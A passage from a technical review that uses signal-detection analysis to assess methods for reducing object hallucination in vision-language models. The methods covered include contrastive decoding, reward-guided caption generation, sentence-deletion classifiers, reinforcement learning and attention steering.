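| Greedy | No | 87.1% | 76.3% | 2.1% | 2.75 | +0.66 |
| Greedy | Yes | 88.5% | 84.6% | 7.6% | 2.45 | +0.21 |

A method meant to reduce fabrication more than tripled it under greedy decoding. Accuracy still rose because the model had been too conservative, and the method added more hits than false alarms.

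*The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) explains why contrastive decoding shifts answers towards yes. When noise hides an object, the model answers no. On the random split, the yes rate was 39% with the real image, 28% with the noisy one and 24% with only the least-attended image tokens. Subtracting a run that leans towards no pushes the answer towards yes. The banana example doesn't apply to questions about whether an object is present, because the model usually answers no when it can't see the object.

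If the gains come from that push, any push towards yes should reproduce them. Yin and colleagues tried two that are unrelated to fabrication. One adds "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt. The other changes the output layer so that the model answers yes whenever the probabilities of yes and no differ by less than a set amount, which is the same as lowering the threshold. The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5-7B with greedy decoding. The rates are calculated from accuracy and yes rates.

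| Method | H | F, random | d′, random | F, adversarial | d′, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3% | 2.1% | 2.75 | 9.0% | 2.05 |
| Visual contrastive | 85.0% | 7.8% | 2.46 | 21.2% | 1.84 |
| Self-introspective | 80.3% | 4.5% | 2.55 | 15.6% | 1.86 |
| Yes prompt | 77.8% | 2.6% | 2.71 | 10.3% | 2.03 |
| Modified output layer | 83.8% | 4.6% | 2.67 | 16.5% | 1.96 |

On the random split, the modified output layer raised accuracy by 2.5 points, visual contrastive decoding by 1.5, and self-introspective decoding by 0.8. The prompt raised accuracy by only 0.5 points on this model, but by 3.5 on the 13-billion-parameter version, where it beat both contrastive methods.

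Every method in the table lowered d′, including the modified output layer, which only moves the threshold and cannot have changed the evidence. Its d′ fell because d′ assumes that the two evidence distributions are equally wide, and they are not. Its results lie on the same ROC curve as the unsteered ones, and the z-ROC slope between them is 0.73 to 0.78, depending on the split, whereas equal widths would give a slope of 1. Part of the fall in d′ under contrastive decoding is therefore also an artefact.

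The artefact does not account for all of the difference. On the random split, self-introspective decoding and the modified output layer had almost the same false-alarm rate, but the modified output layer's hit rate was 3.5 points higher. With a slope of 0.78, lowering the threshold until the false-alarm rate reached 7.8% would have given a hit rate of about 88%, compared with 85% for visual contrastive decoding. Both contrastive methods did slightly worse on these questions than simply changing the threshold would have.

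Pushing a model towards yes should also lower its accuracy when it already says yes too often. On POPE questions about GQA, another image collection, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered yes to 54% of the questions in the adversarial split. Visual contrastive decoding raised that to 63% and lowered accuracy from 80.9% to 78.0%.

Contrastive decoding also improves on a sampling baseline because its plausibility cut-off makes sampling more like greedy decoding. Yin and colleagues give the example of a question about a cell phone that isn't there, where the model's probability of yes is 8.8%. Greedy decoding always gives the correct answer, no, while sampling answers yes about once in eleven tries. Because 8.8% is less than a tenth of the 91.2% probability of no, the cut-off removes yes from the candidates, and sampling then always answers no too. In detection terms, sampling a yes/no answer is equivalent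 to adding random noise with a standard deviation of about 1.8 logits to the margin, which widens both curves, and the cut-off removes much of this noise.

Applying the cut-off without the subtraction raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on the adversarial GQA questions from 75.1% to 76.3%, while the three contrastive methods reached 75.8% to 76.4%. On MSCOCO, the cut-off alone and instruction contrastive decoding had identical accuracies on all three splits. The cut-off accounts for a smaller share of the gain from visual contrastive decoding on the random MSCOCO split, 1.8 of 4.2 points, but the model answered no too often there, so the push towards yes also helped.

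Huo and colleagues had already noticed that results depend heavily on the cut-off. Without it, visual and instruction contrastive decoding scored below plain sampling on POPE, which they took as evidence that noisy images and misleading prompts mostly add noise. Self-introspective decoding still scored 2 to 4 points above plain sampling. Its contrast may be better, but the gain could also come from widening the margins between token scores, which would make sampling more like greedy decoding.

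### Whether the shift tracks the object

Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) examined the shift itself on each question in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*. They ran LLaVA-1.5-7B on 9,000 POPE questions and kept its yes answers, of which about 260 were fabrications and 3,453 were correct. A useful shift would push the fabrications away from yes but not the correct answers. They measured this with an AUC, here the probability that a randomly chosen fabrication is pushed away from yes more strongly than a randomly chosen correct answer. An AUC of 0.5 means the shift is unrelated to fabrication.

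| Variant | AUC | 95% interval | Mean shift, fabrications | Mean shift, correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual | 0.523 | 0.49–0.55 | +3.32 | +3.60 |
| Instruction | 0.639 | 0.60–0.67 | −0.17 | −0.06 |
| Self-introspective | 0.691 | 0.66–0.72 | +1.61 | +3.11 |

Visual contrastive decoding shifted 96.5% of the fabrications further towards yes, and shifted the correct answers by about as much. The misleading instruction shifted answers in the right direction, but the shift was far too small to matter against a median margin of 3.16. Self-introspective decoding had the highest AUC only because it shifted fabrications towards yes less than it shifted correct answers.

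To check that the test could detect a useful shift, Bendre and colleagues built an artificial one that suppressed "yes" when the object was probably absent. Its AUC was about 0.89. They also report that whether an answer was fabricated explains less than 3% of the variation in any of the shifts. This adds little to the AUCs, because only 7% of the "yes" answers were fabricated, and at that rate even an AUC of 0.69 corresponds to roughly 3%.

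The model's activations contain the information that a better shift would need. Bendre and colleagues trained simple classifiers, known as probes, to predict from the activations whether the object was present. By layer 8 of 32, the probe had an AUC of 0.958. Probes trained on the degraded runs still had AUCs of 0.78 to 0.94 at the output layer. Much of the evidence about the object is therefore present in both runs and cancels out in the subtraction.

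An AUC of 0.958 converts to a sensitivity of 2.44, only a little above the 2.31 of the model's own answers, so the probe did not find much knowledge that the model fails to use. The AUC may also be too high. The three POPE splits share the same questions about present objects, so each of these questions appears three times among the 9,000. Unless Bendre and colleagues kept the copies together when they divided the data into training and test sets, the probe was trained on some of its test questions.

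Their most informative control replaces the shift with a constant. For each variant, they averaged the shift over all 9,000 questions and added that average to every margin. This keeps the average shift but removes everything that depends on the image. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published accuracies and yes rates.

| Method | Accuracy | Accuracy with its average shift as a constant | d′ | c |
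|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 85.5% | – | 2.31 | +0.43 |
| Visual | 85.0% | 86.5% | 2.08 | +0.08 |
| Instruction | 85.0% | 84.9% | 2.32 | +0.49 |
| Self-introspective | 85.9% | 86.4% | 2.23 | +0.26 |

For two of the three variants, the constant worked better than the real shift. A constant of about 0.85, tuned on the same questions, reached 86.9%, more than any contrastive method. This comparison uses the same scores throughout and requires no assumption about the widths of the curves.

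Self-introspective decoding is a test case for the defenders because it pushed correct yes answers almost twice as much as fabrications. If that difference carried new information, sensitivity should have risen, but it fell slightly, from about 2.3 to 2.23, as hits rose from 76.8% to 80.2% and false alarms from 5.8% to 8.4%. Allowing for a z-ROC slope of 0.75, a lower threshold alone would have given about 81% hits at that false-alarm rate. The larger push to present objects added no measurable sensitivity, as one would expect if the subtraction mostly stretched the margins.

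The AUC test covers only questions the model answered "yes", but a push towards "yes" mainly changes answers that were "no". The hit and false-alarm rates capture those changes. Visual contrastive decoding added about 295 hits and 335 false alarms, so the answers it flipped from "no" to "yes" were wrong more often than right.

### Captions

Captioning has no single bias towards answering yes, and the cut-off matters more. Bendre and colleagues compared sampling, two contrastive methods, the cut-off alone and greedy decoding on 500 photographs. Each cell gives CHAIR-s, then CHAIR-i, in per cent.

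| Model | Sampling | Visual contrastive | Self-introspective | Cut-off alone | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 57.4 / 17.3 | 57.2 / 17.4 | 51.8 / 15.0 | 53.4 / 16.3 | 50.0 / 13.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 31.2 / 10.4 | 28.8 / 8.9 | 29.6 / 9.9 | 23.5 / 7.5 | 22.8 / 7.3 |
| InternVL3-8B | 33.5 / 9.1 | 33.5 / 9.5 | 33.2 / 9.3 | 29.7 / 8.4 | 29.4 / 8.1 |

Greedy decoding produced the least fabrication on all three models. On the two newer ones, the cut-off alone did nearly as well, and adding the subtraction made the captions worse. The table has no figures for recall or length, so it does not show whether greedy captions also omit more.

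Bendre and colleagues attribute the gains to the cut-off making sampling almost greedy, but it does so only at high values of β. They measured how much vocabulary two answers share, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the overlap between cut-off sampling and greedy decoding was 0.34 with no cut-off, 0.41 at the default β of 0.1 and 0.97 at β = 1. At the default setting, the cut-off probably helps mainly by excluding the unlikely words that sampling would sometimes pick.

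They then kept the cut-off but replaced the contrastive adjustment with random numbers that had the same average and spread. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, this lowered CHAIR-s from 57.2% to 51.4% for visual contrastive decoding and barely changed it for self-introspective decoding (51.8% to 51.5%). Random numbers contain no information about the image, so the real adjustment was harmful in visual contrastive decoding and useless in self-introspective decoding. The noise also scored 2 points better than the cut-off alone, which suggests that differences of that size on 500 images can be chance, including self-introspective decoding's small lead over the cut-off on LLaVA-1.5-7B.

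The adjustment also raised the logits of most fabricated object words that appeared in the captions, on every model and with every method. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a word whose logit rises is more likely to appear. Examining the ten highest-scoring candidates at each step avoids most of this selection effect. Among those candidates, self-introspective decoding on LLaVA-1.5-7B worked as intended, raising the logits of 59% of real object words and lowering those of 61% of fabricated ones. In the other eight combinations of model and method, this pattern was absent or too weak to count.

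*What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the same sort of contrast to detect fabricated words. It measured how much the image raised each word's log-probability compared with a run without visual features. On 50 images, this gap predicted which words were fabricated with an AUC of 0.588. The paper describes this as better than entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty, which scored 0.380. But reversing the entropy prediction would give an AUC of 0.620, which is higher than the gap's.

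The paper's own decoding method, which penalises words with a small gap, shows the same pattern on POPE's adversarial split. Compared with ordinary beam search, which keeps several candidate texts at once, it raised hits from 76% to 82% and false alarms from 9% to 17%. Sensitivity fell from 2.06 to 1.88.

### What the defenders have left

Huo and colleagues report that self-introspective decoding beats both sampling and greedy decoding. On MSCOCO's adversarial split, accuracy rose from 79.3% to 83.3%. Yin and colleagues tested the same model on the same split and measured 83.6% without the method and 82.3% with it. Huo and colleagues' own figures are also inconsistent. Their accuracy and F1 for self-introspective decoding imply a hit rate of 91% on the random split and 79% on the adversarial one. The two rates should match, because both splits contain the same questions about present objects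 and greedy decoding should give the same answers each time.

For captions, Huo and colleagues found that their method lowered LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR-s under greedy decoding from 49.6% to 44.2%, but Yin and colleagues found an increase from 21.6% to 24.9%. Bendre and colleagues sampled their contrastive captions, so their results don't resolve this disagreement.

The poor results of instruction contrastive decoding are more understandable. Wang, Pan and colleagues designed it for models such as InstructBLIP, whose connector reads the prompt while extracting features from the image, so a misleading instruction changes the image features that the decoder receives. LLaVA's connector doesn't receive the prompt, which may be why Bendre and colleagues found a shift close to zero on LLaVA, the only model on which they analysed the shifts.

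The original motivation fits questions with unusual answers better than questions about presence. *MAGIC* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares contrastive methods on 13,251 questions, most of them multiple-choice, using an existing benchmark, DRBench. The benchmark singles out the questions that a model got wrong and answered the same way when shown a blank image. On this subset, visual contrastive decoding raised Qwen2-VL's accuracy from 6% to 17%, according to results taken from the benchmark's creators. This selection nearly guarantees a gain because almost every answer starts out wrong. On all 13,251 questions, accuracy went from 80.58% to 80.86%.

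Gu and colleagues found that subtracting a blank-image run helped on the selected questions over a wide range of margins, but hurt on ordinary questions unless the margin was very small. They reasonably conclude that the correction should not apply everywhere. Their method applies it only when the two leading answers are close, then restores some of the visual evidence that the subtraction removed. This brought Qwen2-VL to 81.10%, about half a point above no correction.

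Contrastive decoding also interferes with abstention. In *Lost in Contrast*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to identify dishes in photographs. With visual contrastive decoding, the models abstained in 3 of 21,816 responses. The cut-off removes the abstention token before the comparison starts. Telling the model that it may abstain gets the token past the cut-off more often. However, the instruction usually has a stronger effect on the degraded run, where the model can see less, so the subtraction penalizes abstaining.

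Their repair computes the contrast without the abstention instruction and adds it to a real run that has the instruction:

new = real with instruction + α × (real without instruction − degraded without instruction)

On photographs and questions from blind users, this method scored an average of 7.4 points above each model's best rival method, counting both correct answers and justified abstentions. The rivals included ordinary decoding only without the instruction that the model may abstain, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from the contrast and how much from that instruction.

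## Reward-guided generation

In reward-guided generation, the model generates several versions of the next sentence and keeps one based on ratings from separate scorers. This leaves the token scores unchanged, whereas contrastive decoding changes the score of every token. In *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding*, Mañas, D'Oro and colleagues use one scorer for fabricated content, another for omitted content, and a weight that sets the balance between them.

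### How the method works

To caption an image, the program repeats four steps:

1. The model samples k possible next sentences, with k up to 30.
2. The two scorers rate the caption so far with each candidate added.
3. The program combines the two ratings and keeps the candidate with the highest total.
4. It adds that sentence to the caption and starts again, unless the model has ended the text.

The combined score is

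s = w × r_hal + (1 − w) × r_rec

where r_hal rates freedom from fabrication, r_rec estimates object recall, and w is a number between 0 and 1 that the user can change for each caption.

The fabrication scorer is PaliGemma, a small vision-language model that Mañas and colleagues fine-tuned on about 30,000 pairs of responses, one with hallucinations and one without. If r⁺ is the rating of the better response and r⁻ that of the worse one, training minimises

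−log σ(r⁺ − r⁻) + (r⁺ − 1)² + (r⁻)²

where σ is the logistic function. The first term pushes the better response above the worse one. The other two pull the ratings towards 1 and 0, so that they are on a similar scale to recall. The scorer ranked 82% of held-out pairs correctly, but only 68% of pairs from a dataset that was not part of its training.

The recall scorer combines existing tools. The object detector OWLv2 lists the objects in the image, and a language tool picks out the nouns in the caption. The score is the number of nouns close in meaning to a detected object, divided by the number of detected objects. Nouns that match no detected object do not lower the score, so this scorer does not penalise fabrication.

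In a hypothetical example using the same bathroom photograph, the detector finds the toilet, the towel and the toothbrush, but the caption so far mentions only the toilet. One candidate adds the towel, and another adds the towel, the toothbrush and a sink that isn't in the photograph. The fabrication ratings for this example are invented.

| Candidate adds | r_hal | r_rec | s at w = 0.5 | s at w = 0.25 |
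|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towel | 0.9 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Towel, toothbrush, sink | 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

The program fabricates the sink when w = 0.25 and omits the toothbrush, at least for now, when w = 0.5. It switches between the two at w = 0.4.

### The results as a curve

Mañas and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on 5,000 MSCOCO photographs and on AMBER, with 30 candidates per sentence. Each cell below gives, as percentages, CHAIR-i, then CHAIR-s (the share of captions with a fabrication), then recall or coverage.

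| Setting | MSCOCO | AMBER |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 15.05 / 48.94 / 81.30 | 7.6 / 31.8 / 49.3 |
| w = 0 | 24.20 / 73.42 / 85.23 | 14.8 / 65.0 / 64.3 |
| w = 0.25 | 7.67 / 32.63 / 81.56 | 6.5 / 37.7 / 63.8 |
| w = 0.5 | 5.34 / 22.54 / 78.63 | 4.4 / 25.4 / 60.8 |
| w = 0.75 | 4.76 / 19.28 / 76.84 | 3.2 / 17.3 / 56.7 |
| w = 1 | 4.53 / 18.19 / 76.04 | 3.4 / 15.9 / 52.4 |

Raising w reduces both fabrication and recall, apart from a tiny rise in CHAIR-i at the last increase on AMBER. Guidance also improves the trade-off between them compared with greedy decoding. At w = 0.25, recall on MSCOCO is the same as with greedy decoding, but CHAIR-i is half as high. Shorter captions cannot explain this, because the guided captions were longer than the greedy ones at every value of w.

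On AMBER, w = 0.25 gives a lower CHAIR-i and much higher coverage than greedy decoding, but more of the captions contain a fabrication because they name many more objects. At w = 0.5 and above, all three measures are better than with greedy decoding.

The trade-off between fabricated and omitted objects gets steadily worse as w rises. If each object counts once per caption, going from w = 0 to 0.25 on MSCOCO removes between five and six fabricated objects for each real one lost. Going from 0.25 to 0.5 loses slightly more than one real object per fabrication removed, and each of the last two steps loses three or more. Most users would have little reason to go above 0.5 on these images unless they consider a fabrication several times as bad as an omission.

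The balance a given w produces depends on how many objects the images contain. The detector found an average of 21.4 objects in MSCOCO images and 9.9 in AMBER images. Naming one more object raises r_rec by about 0.05 on MSCOCO and 0.10 on AMBER, so each object counts for less toward recall in a crowded scene. Anyone using the method would need to tune w on images like their own.

In one of the paper's examples, a photograph shows an otter beside two frisbees. Greedy decoding called the otter a brown bear. With w = 1, the caption correctly mentioned an otter but gave an accurate but vague description of the frisbees as "two circular objects". With w = 0, it named the otter and a frisbee but added a boat.

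### Where the gain comes from

Comparing more candidate texts does not by itself reduce fabrication. Beam search with 30 beams also compares many candidates, but ranks them by the model's own probabilities. It raised CHAIR-i slightly on MSCOCO, to 15.68%, and from 7.6% to 11.2% on AMBER. The useful information comes from the scorers, which process the image independently of LLaVA. In detection terms, they make the system more sensitive without changing LLaVA's own evidence.

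The quality of the fabrication scorer matters. Mañas and colleagues replaced the trained scorer with SigLIP, an existing model that rates how well a text matches an image. At w = 1 on MSCOCO, this change raised CHAIR-i from 4.5% to 7.2% and lowered recall from 76.0% to 73.7%. It is unclear whether the curve moved at all on MSCOCO with SigLIP. A straight line between its results at w = 0 and w = 0.25 passes almost exactly through the greedy result, although the real curve probably bends below that line. SigLIP was at a disadvantage because it accepts only short texts, so it rated each sentence without the ones before it.

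More training data did not improve the scorer. Adding a preference dataset 2.6 times as large as the others combined raised CHAIR-i at w = 0.5 from 5.3% to 7.8% and lowered recall by a point.

The recall scorer raises a different concern because it calculates nearly the same quantity as the test. Like MSCOCO recall and AMBER coverage, it compares the nouns in a caption with a list of objects. However, its list comes from a different source, a detector that was not very accurate on MSCOCO images (63% precision and 56% recall).

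Scoring with a detector that shares a benchmark's vocabulary can improve results on that benchmark and worsen them elsewhere. The standard version of DETR, an older detector, learned MSCOCO's own object types, while OWLv2 can detect objects outside that list. With w = 0.5, using DETR instead of OWLv2 raised recall on MSCOCO from 78.6% to 82.0% with no change in CHAIR-i, but lowered coverage on AMBER, which has a wider vocabulary, from 60.8% to 53.5%. The main experiments used OWLv2 and improved results on both benchmarks, so the gains are not just a product of MSCOCO's object list.

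These results still concern lists of objects. In another of the paper's examples, a caption produced with w = 0.5 mentioned extra boats beside the real one. CHAIR would not count these as fabrications, because the image contains a boat. Mañas and colleagues leave counts, attributes and spatial relations to future work, along with yes/no questions.

The gains are smaller on models that already fabricate less. On Llama-3.2-Vision, w = 0.5 lowered CHAIR-i on MSCOCO from 5.8% to 4.8% with no loss of recall. On SmolVLM-2, it lowered CHAIR-i from 6.1% to 5.0% and recall by 0.2 points. CHAIR-i fell by about 18% on both models, compared with about 49% on LLaVA-1.5 at equal recall. Sampling for Llama-3.2-Vision and SmolVLM-2 used a temperature of 0.2 instead of 1, which makes the candidates more alike and may have left less variety among them for the scorers to rank.

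Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026, *Mitigating Multimodal Hallucination via Phase-wise Self-reward*) also trained a scorer, but without human preference labels, using LLaVA-1.5's own judgements of whether its phrases matched the image. They use no recall scorer. On AMBER, CHAIR-i fell from 7.8% to 3.9%, but coverage also fell, from 51.0% to 48.2%. In their comparison table, the 62.5% coverage for Mañas and colleagues' method is a SmolVLM-2 result, although it appears to be for LLaVA-1.5.

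### What more candidates buy

With w = 1, sampling ten candidates per sentence lowered CHAIR-i on MSCOCO from 15.05% to 5.76%. Sampling thirty lowered it to 4.53%, so the first ten gave 88% of the reduction. Greedy decoding took 1.35 seconds per caption, ten candidates took 6.8 seconds and thirty took 14.8. The time grows more slowly than the amount of text because the hardware generates the candidates in parallel.

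Choosing sentence by sentence is much more efficient than choosing among whole captions. Choosing from five candidates per sentence led to less fabrication than choosing from thirty complete captions. For example, if a caption has five sentences, each with a 30% chance of containing a fabrication, only 17% of complete captions will be free of fabrication. With a perfect scorer, choosing from five complete captions gives a 60% chance of getting a clean one, while choosing from five candidates for each sentence gives a 99% chance for the same amount of generated text.

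Best-of-N sampling generates N responses and keeps the one with the highest score. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) finds that performance can fall as N grows, because a larger set is more likely to include responses that the scorer wrongly rates highly. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) finds the same weakness when performance is measured by how often one response beats another, and proposes a variant that provably removes it. In the tests by Mañas and colleagues, fabrication of objects in captions was still falling at thirty candidates, so the search had not yet reached the point where more candidates make the results worse.

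The recall scorer does not penalize fabrication, so using it alone (w = 0) raised recall by 4 points and CHAIR-i by 9. Some of the increase in CHAIR-i may come from sampling at a high temperature, which on its own makes LLaVA-1.5 fabricate more than greedy decoding does.

### Deleting sentences with a classifier

Generating one caption and then removing the doubtful parts takes less computation and still gives an adjustable balance between fabrication and omission. In *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, Sun, Atarashi and colleagues trained a small classifier to judge whether each token belongs to accurate or fabricated content. Its input is the difference between LLaVA-1.5's last-layer activations with the image and without it. Three object detectors supplied the training labels by checking the objects in captions of 2,000 images.

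The program deletes every sentence in which the share of tokens classified as accurate is below a threshold, t. It can also generate K versions of each sentence, each starting from a different one of the K most probable first tokens, and keep the version with the highest such share. These are the results on 500 MSCOCO photographs.

| Threshold t | Versions K | Recall | CHAIR-i | CHAIR-s | Average words |
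|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (greedy decoding) | – | 79.5% | 13.6% | 47.2% | 88.9 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 73.8% | 9.9% | 34.0% | 76.6 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 70.6% | 8.6% | 28.8% | 70.0 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 66.3% | 7.1% | 22.2% | 62.6 |
| 0.7 | 3 | 68.2% | 6.4% | 22.2% | 65.2 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 61.1% | 5.3% | 16.2% | 54.5 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 63.7% | 5.3% | 17.8% | 58.5 |

With K = 1, the method can only delete sentences, so recall cannot rise. Recall fell by 18 points when the method reached a CHAIR-i of 5.3%. Mañas and colleagues started from a similar point and reached the same CHAIR-i with w = 0.5, losing less than 3 points of recall. Deleting a sentence removes the real objects in it along with the fabricated one, whereas choosing another sentence can mention other real objects in their place.

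The classifier is still better than stopping early. If each object counts once per caption, t = 0.5 removed 1.3 real objects for each fabricated one, compared with about 3 for the early-stopping rule that Wang, Shen and colleagues tested on the same model. The classifier may have partly learned that later text is less reliable. A version given the activations but not the image had an F1 of 0.64 at identifying fabricated tokens, not far below the full version's 0.72.

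Generating three versions of each sentence helped only a little. Sun and colleagues suggest that either the versions were too similar, because LLaVA-1.5 tends to follow a fixed template whatever its first word, or the classifier was not accurate enough to choose between them. With K = 1, one caption and one set of ratings work for every value of t, so a user can change the threshold without generating anything again.

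### Fixing the balance in training

Reinforcement learning uses the scorer during training instead. The model writes captions, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring captions more likely. The finished model needs only one attempt per caption and no scorer.

Nguyen, Yoon and colleagues (2026) applied this to InstructBLIP in *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning*. They left the model's weights unchanged and trained a 20-token prefix for the prompt, with a penalty for straying too far from the original model's token probabilities. They compared two rewards on MSCOCO.

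| Reward | Precision | Recall | CHAIR-s |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 72.9% | 71.3% | 60.9% |
| Precision (1 − CHAIR-i) | 93.7% | 20.6% | 14.4% |
| F1 of precision and recall | 93.2% | 70.2% | 17.8% |

Rewarding precision alone gained half a point of precision over the F1 reward and lost 50 points of recall. The arithmetic of the two rewards explains why. Suppose a caption mentions M objects, T of them real, and the image contains N. Its precision is T/M, so adding an object that is present with probability p raises expected precision only if p is greater than T/M. A model that is already 94% precise gains only by adding objects it is more than 94% sure of, and it does best by naming very few. The F1 score is 2T/(M + N), and the same addition raises it whenever

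p > F1 / 2

With the precision and recall in the last row, F1 is about 0.80, so the reward favours mentioning an object that is at least 40% likely to be there. This threshold follows from the formula for F1, which doesn't account for how much either error harms a user. Changing it would require a different reward and another training run.

The recall figures are strong, but the reward closely resembled the test because it used the same measures and MSCOCO's own annotations. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced the annotations with a detector's output, CHAIR-s was 22.3%, still far below the original. They report no recall for that version, and the detector could recognize only MSCOCO's 80 object types. The main version's captions also shrank from 110 tokens to 81, so they may have lost other true details even though recall on those 80 types was stable.

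Including recall in the reward does not always prevent short captions. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris et al., 2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with separate rewards for precision, recall and language quality. Without a rule about length, the trained model's captions were 38% shorter than the original model's, and a score combining correctness and completeness fell from 43.3 to 39.0. An upper limit on length did not help. Captions became longer than the original model's only when the language reward also dropped to zero for captions less than half as long as a reference caption.

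Ye and colleagues can adjust the weights of their three rewards, as Mañas and colleagues can adjust w, but changing these weights requires retraining the model. One training run on this 3-billion-parameter model took about 37 hours on eight high-end GPUs.

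## Whether steering improves seeing or only adds caution

Most steering studies use their own baselines, prompts and images, so their results are hard to compare. In *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?*, Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) tested six methods on the same images, using the 7-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and LLaVA-NeXT (also called LLaVA-1.6).

### Six methods under one set-up

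Visual contrastive decoding and M3ID subtract the predictions of a degraded run. AGLA adds the logits from a second run on a partly masked image. CAAC adjusts attention to the image tokens, CEI adds a vector to the activations of layer 10, and AFTER edits the outputs of 64 attention heads.

The table shows how much each method changed CHAIR-s (the share of captions with a fabricated object) and recall, in percentage points, on 500 MSCOCO photographs.

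| Method | LLaVA-NeXT | LLaVA-1.5 | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual contrastive | +9.6 / +5.2 | +7.2 / +0.4 | +8.4 / −0.9 |
| M3ID | +7.8 / +0.5 | +9.6 / +2.6 | +19.0 / −1.7 |
| AGLA | −3.4 / −5.3 | +8.6 / −1.4 | +0.2 / −3.3 |
| CAAC | −3.0 / +0.1 | −8.4 / −5.2 | −12.2 / −2.9 |
| CEI | −2.4 / −0.2 | −15.6 / −11.0 | −20.4 / −6.5 |
| AFTER | −7.2 / −1.8 | −7.0 / −3.1 | −20.2 / −6.3 |

Settings with less fabrication mostly had lower recall too. On LLaVA-NeXT, CHAIR-s and recall correlated at 0.73. On AMBER, coverage correlated at 0.70 with the share of descriptions containing a hallucination. Fazli and colleagues call this pattern "risk suppression", meaning that the model makes fewer false claims because it makes fewer claims overall.

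Each correlation comes from only seven points (the unsteered model and the six methods), so the 95% interval for the 0.73 correlation runs from about zero to 0.96. Correlations from the published tables are similar or higher for the other two models on CHAIR, at 0.90 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.79 for InstructBLIP. On AMBER, the correlation is 0.77 for LLaVA-1.5 but only 0.20 for InstructBLIP.

Fazli and colleagues credit CAAC and CEI with reducing fabrication while keeping recall, but conclude that no method both fabricated less and recalled more than the unsteered model. Their tables contain two exceptions. CAAC did both on LLaVA-NeXT, but recall rose by only 0.1 points, and the three-point fall in CHAIR-s on 500 captions could easily be chance. With AFTER, LLaVA-1.5's coverage on AMBER rose from 48.7% to 51.4% and its hallucinated descriptions fell from 31.3% to 30.3%. AFTER may have had an advantage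 there, because it used AMBER data to select its attention heads and train one of its parts.

CAAC and CEI, which two of the paper's authors helped develop, preserved recall only on LLaVA-NeXT. On LLaVA-1.5, recall fell by 5 points with CAAC and 11 with CEI. Even on LLaVA-NeXT, CEI increased fabrication, from 9.1% to 9.8% of mentioned objects.

A method can improve the evidence for objects and also raise the threshold for mentioning them, so falling recall does not prove that it added only caution. If each object counts once per caption, AFTER lost about 0.6 real objects on LLaVA-1.5 for each fabricated one it removed, CAAC 1.5 and CEI 1.7. Stopping captions early lost about three real objects per fabricated one in experiments by Wang, Shen and colleagues, so all three methods were more selective than a shorter length limit. But a stricter threshold on the evidence for each object might be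 just as selective, and Fazli and colleagues did not test one.

Caption length doesn't explain the losses either. AFTER's captions on LLaVA-NeXT were 25% longer than the unsteered ones but mentioned fewer real objects. CEI's captions on InstructBLIP were also slightly longer, but recall fell by 6.5 points.

Fazli and colleagues also tested the methods on MMStar, a set of 1,500 four-option questions that require the image. No method raised the average score on more than one of the three models. Accuracy on fine-grained perception fell in 14 of the 18 combinations of method and model. But the unsteered models averaged only 32% to 34%, compared with 25% for guessing. Each category has 250 questions, so a category score has a standard error of about three points. The two largest changes were drops of 11.6 points in logical reasoning for CEI on InstructBLIP, to 23%, and 10.4 points in science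 questions for AGLA on LLaVA-1.5, to 15%. Both scores are worse than guessing. These results are stronger evidence that the methods don't help with other visual tasks than that they do harm.

The comparison has other limits. Fazli and colleagues ran each method only at its default settings, even on models its developers had not tried, so the results don't show how each method's performance changes with its settings. The unsteered models used greedy decoding, while AGLA's code samples by default, and sampling alone makes these models fabricate more.

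The models are also old, and a result on LLaVA-1.5 is a poor guide to what the same change will do to a newer model. *When Images Speak Louder* (2025) reports that visual contrastive decoding and ConVis both lowered the POPE score of the newer InternVL-2.5 below the 89.0 it scored without steering. In *Cure or Poison?* (2025), writing the prompt into the image raised Qwen2.5-VL's POPE accuracy from 80.2% to 84.3%, but made LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP answer yes to 99% of the questions.

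### Two causes and one threshold

Si and colleagues explain the trade-off between omissions and fabrications differently. They trace omissions to low confidence and fabrications to learned associations, and they argue that existing methods reduce omissions only by adding fabrications because those methods assume both errors have the same cause.

The published accuracy and F1 for LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE's adversarial split imply that visual contrastive decoding raised the hit rate from 76% to 79% and the false alarm rate from 9% to 21%.

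Si and colleagues then changed the model's attention directly. They used attention heads that tend to focus on the object in the question to find the image regions that received the most and the least attention. Strengthening attention to the high-attention regions pushed the model towards answering yes, and strengthening attention to the low-attention regions pushed it towards no. Both happened whether or not the object was there, and whether or not the original answer was right.

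Steering that affects present and absent objects alike shifts the model's criterion for reporting an object, so these results fit a single threshold well, even if fabrication and omission have separate causes. If each error had its own threshold, simple steering should be able to reduce one without affecting the other, but neither kind of steering did.

To reduce both errors, the steering has to depend on the image. Si and colleagues noticed that high-attention regions tend to cluster when the object is present and scatter when it is absent. Their method, Visual Potential Field Calibration (VPFC), finds the centre of these regions and slightly strengthens attention in a square around it. The square usually covers the object if it is present, which favours answering "yes", and often falls partly on low-attention regions if it is absent, which favours "no". VPFC measures how this small change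 alters the outputs of the attention heads, then adds four times the difference to the outputs of a quarter of the heads.

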